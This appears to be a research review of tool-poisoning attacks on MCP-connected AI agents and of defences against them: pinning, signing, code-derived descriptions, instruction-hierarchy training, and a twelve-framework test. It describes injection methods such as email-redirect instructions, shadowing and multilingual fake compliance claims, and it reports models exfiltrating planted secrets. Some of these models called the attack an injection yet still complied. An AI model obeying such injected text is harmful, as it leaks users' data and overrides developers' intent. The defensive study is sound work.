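Even a perfect display of tool definitions helps only if someone reads it, and the definitions from GitHub's server alone are roughly as long as a hundred-page booklet. A reader can also miss a false statement about what a tool does, because it can look normal.

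### Pinning the approved definition

Software can detect changes much more reliably than a person. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. When the user approves a tool, the client calculates and stores

h = H(D),

where D is the complete definition and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Each time the server sends a definition D′, the client accepts it only if H(D′) = h. Changing a single character of the definition produces a different hash, for all practical purposes.

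Invariant Labs recommended pinning in its original warning and released a scanner ten days later. Its *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presents the scanner as protection against both poisoned descriptions and later changes. In Rashidi's test, the hash changed when the server replaced a harmless description with a hostile one. MCP doesn't require clients to compare hashes, but a client that did would have caught the change, and should also catch the switch in Deadbugz.

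Pinning only checks whether a tool definition has changed since the user approved it. If the definition was malicious at approval, its hash will still match. The server's code can also change while the pinned definition stays the same.

Legitimate updates also change the hash. If the client asks for approval each time, users may start to approve out of habit, though showing them only the words that changed would help. The client should also put the definition's fields in a standard order before calculating the hash, or a harmless reordering will trigger a warning.

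### Signing definitions

A digital signature ties a definition to a publisher. The publisher signs the definition's hash with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved this exact text.

gkanellopoulos, in *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, proposes a standard format for signed tool definitions and a check each time the client receives one. A 2025 proposal called ETDI combines protected definitions with OAuth, a common system for granting access to accounts, and with rules about what each tool may do. Published tests of how well signing stops tool poisoning are hard to find.

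According to gkanellopoulos, the scheme prevents these attacks while an application is running. That is plausible if an outsider takes over an honest company's server but not its signing key. It is false for a hostile publisher, who can sign a poisoned definition like any other, as the people behind Deadbugz could have done with both versions of theirs. Rashidi adds that a signed description can still contain text that the approval screen doesn't show.

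A signature therefore verifies who published a definition, but someone still has to decide which publishers to trust. MCP tool definitions also have no standard field for signatures, so servers and clients would first have to agree on one.

### Writing descriptions from the code

TRUSTDESC, which Ye and colleagues presented in April 2026, discards the supplier's description and writes a new one from the tool's source code. It works in three stages:

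1. Software finds the function that runs when a model calls the tool, and traces the other functions it uses. A language model then removes any code that this tool can never reach.
2. A language model describes what the remaining code does. TRUSTDESC first deletes the programmers' comments, cuts names in the code to 20 characters and removes promotional words from them, so that a hostile author can't use them to influence the description.
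3. An agent tries out the tool to test the description's claims, and TRUSTDESC removes those that turn out to be false.

The last stage caught a mistake about a spreadsheet tool. The model had written that the tool adds a missing equals sign to a formula, but the tool returned an error when the agent left out the sign.

The researchers tested 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones. The new descriptions may have had a small advantage because half the tasks were based on them. Producing each description with Gemini 3 Flash cost 1.3 cents and took about 26 seconds.

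The security evidence is more limited. The researchers collected seven published examples of poisoned tools, and none of the hostile or promotional wording appeared in the new descriptions. This is unsurprising, since TRUSTDESC doesn't copy the old descriptions.

In a harder test, the agent chose between each of 12 tools and a copy in which an attacker had renamed functions and variables to make the tool sound better. Over 15 rounds of changes, it chose the altered copy between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The researchers emphasise that the rate didn't rise over time, but an attacker could keep the names from the best round. With so few tools, though, chance may explain some of the variation.

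TRUSTDESC aims to make tool descriptions match the code. It assumes that the code is not malicious and leaves harmful code to other security software. It also needs access to the code. The researchers had to drop eight of the 20 servers they first selected because those servers ran remotely or required a paid account. A description that matches the code also doesn't always reveal a tool's weaknesses. When the researchers offered an agent a tool and a copy without its security checks, the agent still chose the copy 41.6% of the time.

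### Checking descriptions against the code

Song, Dai and Tao (2026), in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, keep the supplier's description but check it. A language model summarises what the tool's code does, then compares the summary with the description. If the description contains an action the code doesn't support, the method flags the tool. This should work particularly well against shadowing, because a weather tool's code would not normally mention email.

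The researchers tested the method on 377 poisoned and 126 harmless tools. They also tested methods that read only the description, including an existing detector called PromptArmor:

| Method | Poisoned tools missed | Harmless tools flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Description and code, Qwen3-14B | 3.5% | 12.7% |
| Description and code, Qwen3-8B | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Description only, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 91.3% |
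| Description only, PromptArmor | 60.7% | 1.6% |

The two Qwen3-8B rows are the most informative because they use the same model. It flagged nearly every tool when it didn't have the code, but could tell most harmless tools from poisoned ones when it did. The choice of model also matters, since the older Vicuna-7B missed 98.1% of the poisoned tools.

With Qwen3-14B, the method's overall accuracy was 93.8%, but three quarters of the tools were poisoned, so flagging every tool would have scored 75%. In a real catalogue, most tools are presumably harmless. If 10 out of 1,000 were poisoned, then at the rates above the method would flag nearly all 10, but also about 126 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its warnings would be correct.

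The false alarm rate might be lower in practice. Nearly all the false alarms involved tools whose code did less than described, often because the dataset used a simplified stand-in for the real code. These warnings are arguably correct, even if nobody meant any harm.

Like TRUSTDESC, this method checks whether a description is true and needs the source code to do so. It can't judge whether an accurately described tool is safe. If a weather tool's description stated that it sends every location to an advertiser, the tool would pass. Song and colleagues also warn that attackers could mislead the model with deceptive comments in the code, but they did not test this. In two cases, hostile text in a description kept the checking model from returning a usable verdict. Any later change to the definition or the code requires a new check.

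### Remote servers

When a server runs on its supplier's computers, users generally can't inspect its code. Even if the supplier publishes the source code, users may be unable to confirm that the server runs the published version. Clients can still pin a remote server's definitions and check any signatures on them, but neither method shows whether the definitions are true.

Some proposed defences don't depend on the code or on judging the description. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing each call with the user's request before running it, which would probably have caught the wrong recipient in Invariant Labs' email demonstration. Invariant Labs recommends controlling the data that passes between servers, which could stop a weather tool from receiving the contents of a private file. Rashidi wants clients to identify tools by their server as well as their name, so that a hostile tool can't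 take the place of a trusted one.

Comparing a tool call with the user's request works best when the request is specific. If a user asks an agent to send a report to "everyone who needs it", the software has no list of recipients to compare with the call.

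## An experiment on how much authority models give tool descriptions

Attack tests such as MCPTox measure how often a hostile tool description works, but not how much that depends on the instructions being in a tool description. A model might follow the same words just as often if a user typed them. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, put matching instructions in users' messages and in text supplied by tools, and compared how often models followed them.

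### The same instruction in two places

The researchers tested ten open-weight models. Five are "agent-native", meaning their makers advertise tool or agent use as a main aim of the training, and the other five are general models. Both groups range from under 30 billion to more than 200 billion parameters, so size alone is unlikely to explain any difference between them.

The 98 cases form three sets:

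| Set | Cases | Where the hostile instruction is |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | 50 | In a tool's description, to make the model misuse another tool |
| Shadowing | 24 | In the description of one of two harmless-looking tools, to change how the model uses the other |
| Tool result | 24 | In the output of an honestly described tool |

Each case combines a harmful action with an invented reason for it. In one, the model is told to send the user's email to a different address for secure routing. A second version of each case puts the action and the reason in the user's message instead. The researchers ran every version three times on each model. They counted a run as a success if the model called a legitimate tool with the attacker's arguments, a condition that a program can check.

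Their main measure, a controlled form of what they call the Safety Asymmetry Score, is

D = S_tool − S_user,

where S_tool is the success rate when the instruction arrives through a tool's description or result, and S_user is the rate when it arrives in the user's message and the same tools are available. For GPT-OSS 120B, the rates are 47.3% and 36.7%, so D is about +10.5 points. A positive score means that the model follows an instruction more readily if it comes through a tool, and a negative score means that it follows the user's message more readily.

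### Why the tools have to be available

Testing the user's message in an ordinary chat without tools would make the comparison simpler, but the model could only write a reply instead of sending an email. Another language model would then have to judge whether that reply counted as obeying.

Making tools available in the user-message condition reverses the result for Qwen3 Next 80B. The model followed 41.5% of the instructions that came through tools and 16.0% of those in user messages when it had no tools, so it seems to trust tools more than users by 25.5 points. When it had tools in both conditions, it followed 83.7% of the instructions in user messages, and D is −42.2. The model had been reluctant to act without tools and had no special trust in tool text.

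Making tools available raised the user-message rate from 24.3% to 52.5% for the agent-native models and from 54.0% to 77.7% for the general ones. In another control, the models had the same tools but no hostile instruction, and none made a harmful call. The successes in the main test therefore came from the instructions, not from a habit of calling any available tool.

### Agent-native and general models

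These are the results for all 98 cases:

| Model | Group | Through a tool | User's message | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Agent-native | 47.3% | 36.7% | +10.5 |
| GLM 4.6 | Agent-native | 37.1% | 35.4% | +1.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Agent-native | 43.9% | 45.6% | −1.7 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | Agent-native | 34.7% | 61.2% | −26.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | General | 59.2% | 85.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 45.6% | 75.9% | −30.3 |
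| Qwen2.5 72B | General | 39.3% | 74.6% | −35.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 40.1% | 79.3% | −39.1 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | Agent-native | 41.5% | 83.7% | −42.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 25.2% | 73.1% | −48.0 |

D averages −11.6 points for the agent-native models and −35.8 for the general ones. On average, both groups followed about 41% of the instructions that arrived through tools. Most of the difference in D comes from user messages, where the agent-native models followed the same instructions much less often than the general models did.

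Syed and Yasaei test the difference with a regression:

log-odds of success = a + b·tool + c·agent + d·(tool × agent) + e·log(size) + model effect + case effect.

Here `tool` is 1 if the instruction came through a tool, and `agent` is 1 for an agent-native model. The coefficient d measures how the effect of moving an instruction from the user's message to a tool differs between agent-native and general models. Its estimate is 1.71, and exp(1.71) is about 5.5, so the move multiplies the odds of success by a factor about 5.5 times as large for agent-native models as for general ones.

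When the researchers let each model have its own tool effect, d fell to 1.45, with a 95% interval from 1.32 to 1.58. That interval is surprisingly narrow for ten models, since D varies by more than 50 points within the agent-native group alone. A simple rank test on the ten scores in the table gives a p-value of about 0.1, which is not normally significant. The two groups may well differ, but ten models are too few to be sure.

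### Descriptions against results

Agent-native models followed 53.3% of the instructions in poisoned tool descriptions and 6.7% of those in tool results. For general models, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%. Nine of the ten models, all but Gemma 3 27B, followed instructions in descriptions more often than those in results. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and results as data.

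They call this their cleanest evidence because the available tools and the scoring are the same on both sides. But the 50 description cases and the 24 result cases are separate sets with different wording and often different attacks. The researchers matched each case with its own user-message version, not with a case from the other set.

The user-message versions show how persuasive the two sets are when neither has the benefit of a tool. These rates follow from the success counts in the paper's appendix:

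| Set and group | Through a tool | User's message | D | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, agent-native | 53.3% | 60.4% | −7.1 | 12% |
| Results, agent-native | 6.7% | 26.1% | −19.4 | 74% |
| Descriptions, general | 46.0% | 90.1% | −44.0 | 49% |
| Results, general | 16.7% | 43.3% | −26.7 | 62% |

The result cases were much weaker even when placed in the user's message, so some of the gap between 53.3% and 6.7% must come from differences between the attacks.

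For agent-native models, the contrast still holds after this correction. An instruction moved from the user's message to a description succeeded almost as often, while one moved to a tool result lost about three quarters of its successes. For general models, the answer depends on how the discount is calculated. They discounted results more in proportion, but by the researchers' own measure D they discounted descriptions more. On that measure, only five of the ten models favour descriptions over results, instead of nine.

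The published examples suggest why the two sets differ in strength. In the description example, the user-message version has the user ask for the email to go to another address, so a model that complies is doing what its user wants. In the result example, the user pastes in an email containing the hostile instruction and asks for a summary. A well-trained model should ignore an instruction in pasted text, just as it should in a tool result. The attacks also require different actions. In 20 of the 50 description cases, the model only has to change an argument in a call that the user requested. This was also the most successful kind of attack in MCPTox. In the result example, the model has to abandon the summary and send an email that the user didn't ask for.

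Even within a pair, the two versions may match less closely than the researchers describe. They state that the harmful action and the reason are byte-identical and that software enforces this. But in their published description case, the tool version gives a blunt order and the user version makes a polite request in different words, with only the address the same. They may have paraphrased the example for the paper, but if the test cases also differ this much, D partly measures tone.

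Some evidence points the other way. *MCP-ITP* cites earlier work in which attack texts written for tool results succeeded much less often when the attacker moved them into descriptions. An attack probably works best in the place it was written for. A fairer test would include texts written for each place and try every text in both, with the same user request.

### Descriptions against system messages

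Syed and Yasaei also moved the instructions into the system message. Agent-native models then followed 49.7% of them and general models 56.5%, compared with about 41% when they came through tools. They infer that tool descriptions have less authority than the system message.

The figures don't quite support that, because the 41% covers all 98 cases, including the weak tool-result ones. On the 50 description cases alone, agent-native models followed 53.3%. That is higher than their system-message rate, but the system-message rate covers a different mix of cases, and the paper doesn't report it for the description cases alone.

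The success rates probably reflect both how much authority a piece of text has and whether it conflicts with the task. Instructions succeeded more often in user messages (52.5% and 77.7%) than in the system message, although providers intend the system message to have more authority. This is probably because an instruction in the user's message is part of the request, while the same instruction in a system message or a tool description contradicts what the user asked for.

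In another control, the researchers presented the poisoned description as catalogue text for a tool that the model couldn't call, and left a legitimate tool available. Agent-native models followed 25.5% of the poisoned descriptions instead of 53.3%, and general models followed 26.3% instead of 46.1%. Settings such as OpenAI's `allowed_tools`, which let developers turn a tool off but leave its definition in the prompt, might similarly reduce the influence of a hostile description. However, about a quarter of these attacks still worked when the model couldn't call the tool.

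### Inside two of the models

Syed and Yasaei looked for signs of the hostile text in the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to tell poisoned prompts from harmless ones of similar length. In Llama, the probes were right 87% to 93% of the time for tool descriptions and 95% to 99% for user messages. In the deeper layers, a probe trained on one kind of prompt did little better than chance on the other.

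They then used activation patching, which copies the model's internal state at one layer from one run into another. In Llama, copying the state from a poisoned run into a harmless one at layer 48 or 64 (of 80) moved the output towards the poisoned run's, and copying in the other direction moved it towards the harmless run's. The first word of the output differed between the two runs in only 6 of 50 cases, so this result rests on few visible changes. In GPT-OSS 120B, the effect grew steadily from the first layer to the last.

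The researchers conclude that both models represent hostile text in a non-linear way that linear probes miss. That is hard to reconcile with the probes' accuracy of about 90%. The results are equally consistent with a linear signal that differs between descriptions and user messages, in which case a monitor would need training examples of both. The researchers didn't run either experiment on tool results, so the internal evidence can't explain the contrast between descriptions and tool results.

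### Conditions the experiment leaves out

All ten models have open weights, and none is newer than 2025. Syed and Yasaei acknowledge that closed commercial models may behave differently.

The researchers used no system prompt, while most real applications have one. A developer's rule that email may only go to addresses the user has named would give the model a reason to reject many of these instructions. But a long system prompt could also make an instruction in a tool description less conspicuous, and the experiment can't show which effect is larger.

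Each case also starts with a single user request, although the model can make several tool calls to answer it. Real agents work for longer, and a tool description stays in the context throughout. An attacker could adapt to earlier refusals, or wait until the user asks for something that makes the hostile instruction look reasonable.

What "through a tool" means also differs between models. In GPT-OSS, tool definitions go in the developer message. Gemma 3 has no special tokens for tools, so whoever hosted it had to choose how to write the definitions into the prompt. Gemma 3's score of −48.0, the lowest of the ten, might partly reflect that choice.

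The success rates depend heavily on the test. On 379 cases from MCPTox, which imitate real servers more closely, the same ten models followed 1.8% to 20.8% of the poisoned descriptions, compared with 16% to 73% in the researchers' own cases. The models' rankings on the two tests had a moderate correlation of 0.62, but the 95% interval is wide, from 0.05 to 0.87.

### Position, role and label

Moving an instruction from a tool description to a user message changes how early the model reads it, and also changes the message's role and the label or heading above the text. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these separately. They wrote 1,080 scenarios with incompatible instructions, such as different styles for the same field name, and recorded which one each model followed. They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families.

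Models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. These ranges are across models and exclude replies that followed neither instruction.

Within a message, the models favoured the earlier instruction, which is the opposite of OpenAI's rule for instructions of equal rank. This was also true in gpt-oss's developer message. If tool descriptions behave like the instructions in this test, a template that puts tools after the developer's text, as Harmony and Qwen3 do, is better for the developer than one that puts them before it, as Anthropic's does. But the researchers didn't test tool definitions or any Claude model.

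The role of a message gave less protection than providers intend. In tasks of choosing a tool or a file, a policy placed first in the real system or developer message won less often than the same policy in a user message with a label, by 6 to 49 points across all the models. This fits the low system-message rates in Syed and Yasaei's experiment, and it suggests that some of the discount they found for tool descriptions comes from the kind of message that holds them, not from distrust of tools.

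But position can't easily explain why tool results did so badly in their experiment. A tool result arrives after the user's message, and the Qwen models usually follow the later message. Laddha and colleagues tested tool results and found that the weight models gave them varied. When a tool result contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's, Qwen3.5-27B followed the user 76% of the time and Qwen3-14B only 53%, both without reasoning.

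When two instructions conflicted, at most 2.9% of the models' replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, according to the researchers' keyword count. If a model follows a tool author's instruction over a developer's, the developer is therefore unlikely to learn about it from the model's answer.

### Training on the instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which introduced the concept, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on conversations in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one. For attacks through tools, they had another model insert instructions into web search results, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if those instructions weren't there. They assumed that any instruction that appears while the model is browsing or using a tool is illegitimate.

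They made no such assumption about tool definitions. In their scheme, the system message has the highest rank, contains the list of available tools, and can come only from the application's developer. That was reasonable when developers wrote their own tools, but it doesn't fit a host that copies definitions from strangers' servers.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from OpenAI, keeps the same division, counting tool definitions as part of the system message and calling tool results untrusted. Its dataset contains simple tasks, such as never revealing a PIN. During training, an attacking model writes a lower-ranked message that tries to make the trained model break the task's rule. The attacker can test several drafts on the trained model before submitting one, and a short Python program checks the trained model's final reply.

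The researchers define the correct behaviour with sets of replies. Let B₀ contain every possible reply and Cᵢ the replies that satisfy the i-th role, counting down from the system message. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none is.

If a weather app's developer requires Celsius and the user asks for Fahrenheit, no reply satisfies both, so the model ignores the user. Now suppose the demand for Fahrenheit is in a tool description inside the developer's message. Both demands then belong to the developer role, and no reply satisfies it. Read literally, the formula drops everything the developer asked for. Neither the formula nor the researchers' separate rule for conflicts within a rank depends on who wrote the text.

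The training worked well for the conflicts it covers. GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on an internal prompt-injection test rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. The share of tasks on which someone succeeded fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, or to 7.1% when a second model checked the replies. GPT-5 Mini did slightly worse in ordinary use, where its win rate against the older o1 in a comparison of chat replies fell from 71% to 66%.

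In these tests, the hostile text is in a user message or a tool result. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) also describes prompt injection as malicious instructions in tool outputs. The score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%, which is less encouraging for tools whose definitions are in the developer message.

As with altered chat templates, better training could even give hostile text in a high-ranked message more influence. GPT-OSS 120B, which OpenAI trained to rank developers above users, fits that pattern. In Syed and Yasaei's experiment, it followed 64% of the instructions in poisoned descriptions but only 39% of the matching ones in user messages. The smaller GPT-OSS 20B had nearly equal rates of 62% and 59%, so the hierarchy doesn't fully explain the difference.

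Researchers outside OpenAI mostly set the same boundary. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) trains models on conflicts with lower-ranked context such as tool outputs. On tasks with conflicting instructions, the best version scored 70.7 using a Qwen model but only 15.2 using a Llama model. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses only conflicts between system and user messages.

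*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) uses an instruction hierarchy with five levels instead of the usual three or four. From the top, these are the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for an individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. The hierarchy has no separate level for tool definitions.

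Their training penalises some violations more than others. If text at level j overrides an instruction at level i, with the levels numbered 0 to 4, the model has to prefer the correct reply by a margin that grows with

δ = α × (j − i) × (4 − i).

With the paper's α of 0.3, δ is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 when a tool output overrides the platform's rules and 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 when it overrides the user. If a tool description sits inside the developer's system prompt, i and j are equal and δ is zero. In the paper's data, instructions from the same level are examples of what the model should obey.

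Bolliger and Jäger's design could accommodate tool definitions. It marks each level with its own special tokens and adds a learned signal to every token that indicates its level. A provider could put third-party descriptions on a sixth level, even if they stay in the same part of the prompt. That would raise the number of pairs of levels to train on from 10 to 15. They tested their method on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, so it is unclear how well it would work in a large commercial one.

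Other defences depend on a similar separation. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in a part of the prompt reserved for untrusted content. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which both failed against tool-poisoning attacks. This training can't help much if the software puts the hostile description in the trusted part of the prompt.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a few fixed roles are too coarse for agents with many sources of text. A host could instead label each piece of text with a priority, ranking the weather company's description below the developer's instructions. Current models don't follow such labels reliably enough for security. Laddha and colleagues gave instructions explicit priorities, and even with only two levels, every model respected them in less than 95% of its replies.

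A lower rank also wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the model needs the description to use the tool. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats a tool's results as content for a task unless the developer gives that tool authority over a particular decision, for instance by telling the model to obey a permission checker. A similar rule could apply to tool descriptions. A developer who installs a weather tool could be taken to accept its author's instructions on how to call that tool, but not on where to send email. Training examples could reward a model for following the description's instructions on calling the tool and ignoring any about email.

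That would address shadowing, but not a description that causes the model to misuse the tool it describes. For example, an instruction to put the user's last message in the weather tool's `location` field looks like an instruction about how to call that tool.

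## A test of twelve agent frameworks

Most attack tests give tool definitions directly to a model. In a working application, the definitions often go through an agent framework first, which could check them. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tests whether any popular frameworks check them.

### From a Python function to a definition

Developers who use a framework rarely write JSON definitions by hand. They write an ordinary function, and the framework derives the definition from it. In Python, the weather tool might look like this:

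```python
def get_current_weather(
    location: str,
    unit: Literal["celsius", "fahrenheit"] = "celsius",
) -> str:
    """Look up the weather in a town or city right now.

    Args:
        location: Place name followed by its country, such as Paris, France
        unit: Unit for the temperature
    """
    return fetch_report(location, unit)
```

`str` and `Literal[...]` are type hints, which declare what kind of value each parameter takes. The text between triple quotation marks is the docstring. Each part of the function has its counterpart in the definition:

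| In the function | In the tool definition |
|---|---|
| Function name | `name` |
| Docstring | `description` |
| Type hints | `type` and `enum` |
| A default value | The parameter is not in the `required` list |
| The code itself | Nothing |

With LangChain, the most downloaded framework in the test, the developer writes `@tool` on the line above the function. LangChain's guide to tools requires type hints and uses the docstring as the tool's description. According to LangChain's reference page *tool*, the library separates out the explanations of individual parameters only if the developer asks it to. By default, `location` therefore has no description of its own, and the model has to find the explanation in the tool's main description. A developer can also supply a separate description that replaces the docstring, so someone who reviews only the docstring could miss the text that the model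 reads.

OpenAI's Agents SDK does split the docstring. According to OpenAI's *ツール*, the Japanese edition of its guide to tools, the SDK recognises three common docstring styles and tries to detect which one the developer used. The detection may be wrong, so the developer can also name the style.

The guide's weather example takes a location as latitude and longitude. Its schema defines those two fields separately and refers to them with a `$ref`. If the early gpt-oss renderer received that schema unchanged, it would write `location: any`, and the model would have to guess that the tool takes coordinates.

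A definition can also understate what a tool receives. In LangChain, a function can take a `runtime` parameter, which gives it access to the conversation, stored user data and more. LangChain leaves this parameter out of the schema, so the model may see a definition whose only parameter is a city while the function can read the whole conversation. There are good reasons for this, since a tool may need a user's account number that the model shouldn't choose. But the model then can't tell from the definition what data a tool gets.

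### Tools as Python code

smolagents, Hugging Face's framework, offers two kinds of agent. Hugging Face's *Agents* describes one that writes tool calls as JSON and another, `CodeAgent`, that writes Python. For the weather in Paris, a `CodeAgent` might write:

```python
report = get_current_weather(location="Paris, France", unit="celsius")
print(report)
```

smolagents writes each tool's name, description and types into the agent's system prompt. Hugging Face's *Building good agents* reproduces an early version of that prompt, which introduces the tools as "basically Python functions which you can call with code". The tool descriptions come next, followed by ten rules that the agent must always follow. A stranger's description therefore sits between two passages by the framework's own developers.

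A model that writes code has to handle a result before reading it, so it helps to know the result's format in advance. According to Hugging Face's tutorial on tools, smolagents can add an MCP tool's output schema to the prompt, though this setting is off by default. Pydantic, which makes the framework Pydantic AI, has a "code mode" that also presents tools as function signatures, which it considers easier for models to understand than raw JSON schemas.

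When a tool comes from an MCP server, the framework passes on the name, description and schema that the server sends instead of converting a function. A description written by a third party then appears in the same place as a docstring written by the application's developer.

### The set-up

Shaikh and Montaruli work at Dynatrace, a company that sells software for monitoring other software. They tested 11 frameworks and, for comparison, OpenAI's API without a framework. A proxy let all 12 configurations also use models from companies other than OpenAI. The researchers wrote 45 attack scenarios and ran each one with 18 models in every configuration, for a total of 12 × 18 × 45 = 9,720 runs from July 22 to 24, 2026.

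In each run, the framework connected to two MCP servers. A benign one had five tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious one supplied the poisoned tool. The researchers planted a secret in a folder. The user's request was harmless, but the malicious text was meant to make the model read the secret, send it to an outside address, or take a similar step. The address belonged to a web server where the researchers logged every request.

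In 26 of the 45 scenarios, the hostile text was in a tool's description. The others used parameter schemas, annotations, tool results and a few other routes. Four of them used a special channel, such as an MCP notification, in name only and did not test the channel itself.

### Three grades of evidence

MCPTox and similar tests record which call a model makes. Here the frameworks actually ran the calls, so Shaikh and Montaruli could also check what happened next. They sorted the 2,113 successful attacks by the strength of the evidence:

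| Evidence | Runs | Share of successes | Share of scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the monitored server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request without the secret reached it | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The framework ran a harmful call, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

Counting only the runs that ended in either success or resistance, the overall attack success rate is 2,113 / 9,215 = 22.9%.

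In 1,067 of the runs in the last row, the model put the monitored address into a call to one of the hostile server's own tools. These tools were stand-ins that recorded the call and sent nothing further. A real attacker would have received the call's arguments, though the researchers don't report how many of these calls contained the secret. In another 290 runs, the model read the planted file but didn't send it anywhere. The 22.9% is a fair measure of how often models acted on the hostile text, but it is about eight times the rate of confirmed leaks.

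The verdicts seem reliable. The researchers read 1,259 transcripts by hand and ran the whole test twice. The overall rate differed by 0.1 percentage points between the two runs, and 93.5% of the individual verdicts were the same.

### Nine configurations alike, three different

| Configuration | Attack success rate | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | It rarely completed outgoing calls |
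| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | It refused tools with duplicate names |
| Nine others | 23.4% to 26.1% | |
| smolagents | 34.4% | It presented tools as code |

The nine include LangChain at 24.2% and the bare OpenAI API at 25.3%, so adding a framework usually made no difference to the average. The researchers compared the nine with the statistic

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where O is the number of successes or failures in a configuration and E the number expected if all nine had the same underlying rate. The result was 3.30, with a p-value of 0.91, so differences at least this large would be very common by chance alone. This doesn't prove that the nine are equal. All of them faced the same models and scenarios, which makes their totals more alike than those of independent samples, and the researchers themselves don't treat the figure as a formal test.

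Pydantic AI's lower rate comes from 14 scenarios in which the hostile server reused the name of a legitimate tool. In those scenarios, Pydantic AI stopped with an error before calling a model, and the researchers scored those 250 runs as resistant. Excluding them, its rate is 123 / 492 = 25.0%, about the same as the others.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to five other frameworks: LangChain, Google ADK, DSPy, LlamaIndex and smolagents. Their MCP connectors also fail, or drop one tool, when two tools have the same name. For these frameworks, the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the hostile definition. Pydantic AI therefore got credit for a kind of failure that the researchers worked around in the other five. In ordinary use, some of the five might block some of the same attacks.

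With AG2, no request reached the monitored server from any of the 18 models. The models still wrote the harmful calls, but AG2's software rarely completed them. The researchers warn developers not to choose AG2 for security because of this result. They didn't measure how often each configuration completed tasks when there was no attack, so AG2 may have failed at legitimate web requests just as often.

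For smolagents, they suggest that models have learned to resist attacks in structured tool definitions, but that this training carries over poorly to Python. That's reasonable, but the test doesn't isolate this effect, because the framework's code format also changes where the definitions go and how the model makes calls. Running the same attacks on smolagents' JSON agent would have been a useful control.

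### From 0.4% to 49.7%

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework:

| Model | Successful attacks | Scored runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
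| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did much worse than Mistral Large 2, so newer models are not always safer. The researchers think this is most likely because the companies have invested different amounts in safety training, but they can't separate the effect of that investment from the effects of other differences between the models.

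DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 may have low rates because they made few tool calls of any kind in this set-up. Each model's rate was the same across the nine similar configurations, which would be odd if the model were assessing each attack separately. Gemma 3 also followed about a quarter of the hostile instructions that came through tools in Syed and Yasaei's experiment. Without a measure of ordinary task success, there is no way to confirm this explanation.

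In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the attack as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. Four cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that a warning in a model's answer doesn't prove that the model resisted. Because the warning came before the call, an application that watched for such statements could have paused the agent in time.

Most resistance was less visible, at least in older models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly refused in only 17 of the 453 runs where it resisted, so a user would usually not have learned that a connected server was hostile. Claude Opus 4.8 disclosed the problem more often, citing the poisoned description in 223 refusals.

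Success rates also varied widely with the kind of attack. Hostile instructions in Chinese or German that claimed to be a compliance requirement succeeded 66.0% of the time. Text hidden with Unicode characters never succeeded in 209 runs. This result is reassuring about the invisible text that Rashidi got past an approval screen, but judging by the number of runs, only one scenario seems to have used this method.

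### What the averages hide

The overall rate of 22.9% depends on which models the researchers included, so it doesn't measure the risk to a particular application. For the five Claude models alone, the rate would be 6.3% (163 of 2,582).

The similar averages for the nine configurations also hide differences in how individual models scored across them. A typical model scored 10.2 percentage points higher in its best configuration than in its worst. That is four or five of the 45 scenarios, and much of the gap could be chance, since about three in 45 verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the test. But Llama 4 Maverick had a gap of 36.5 points, or about 16 scenarios, so a developer using that model would have good reason to test several frameworks.

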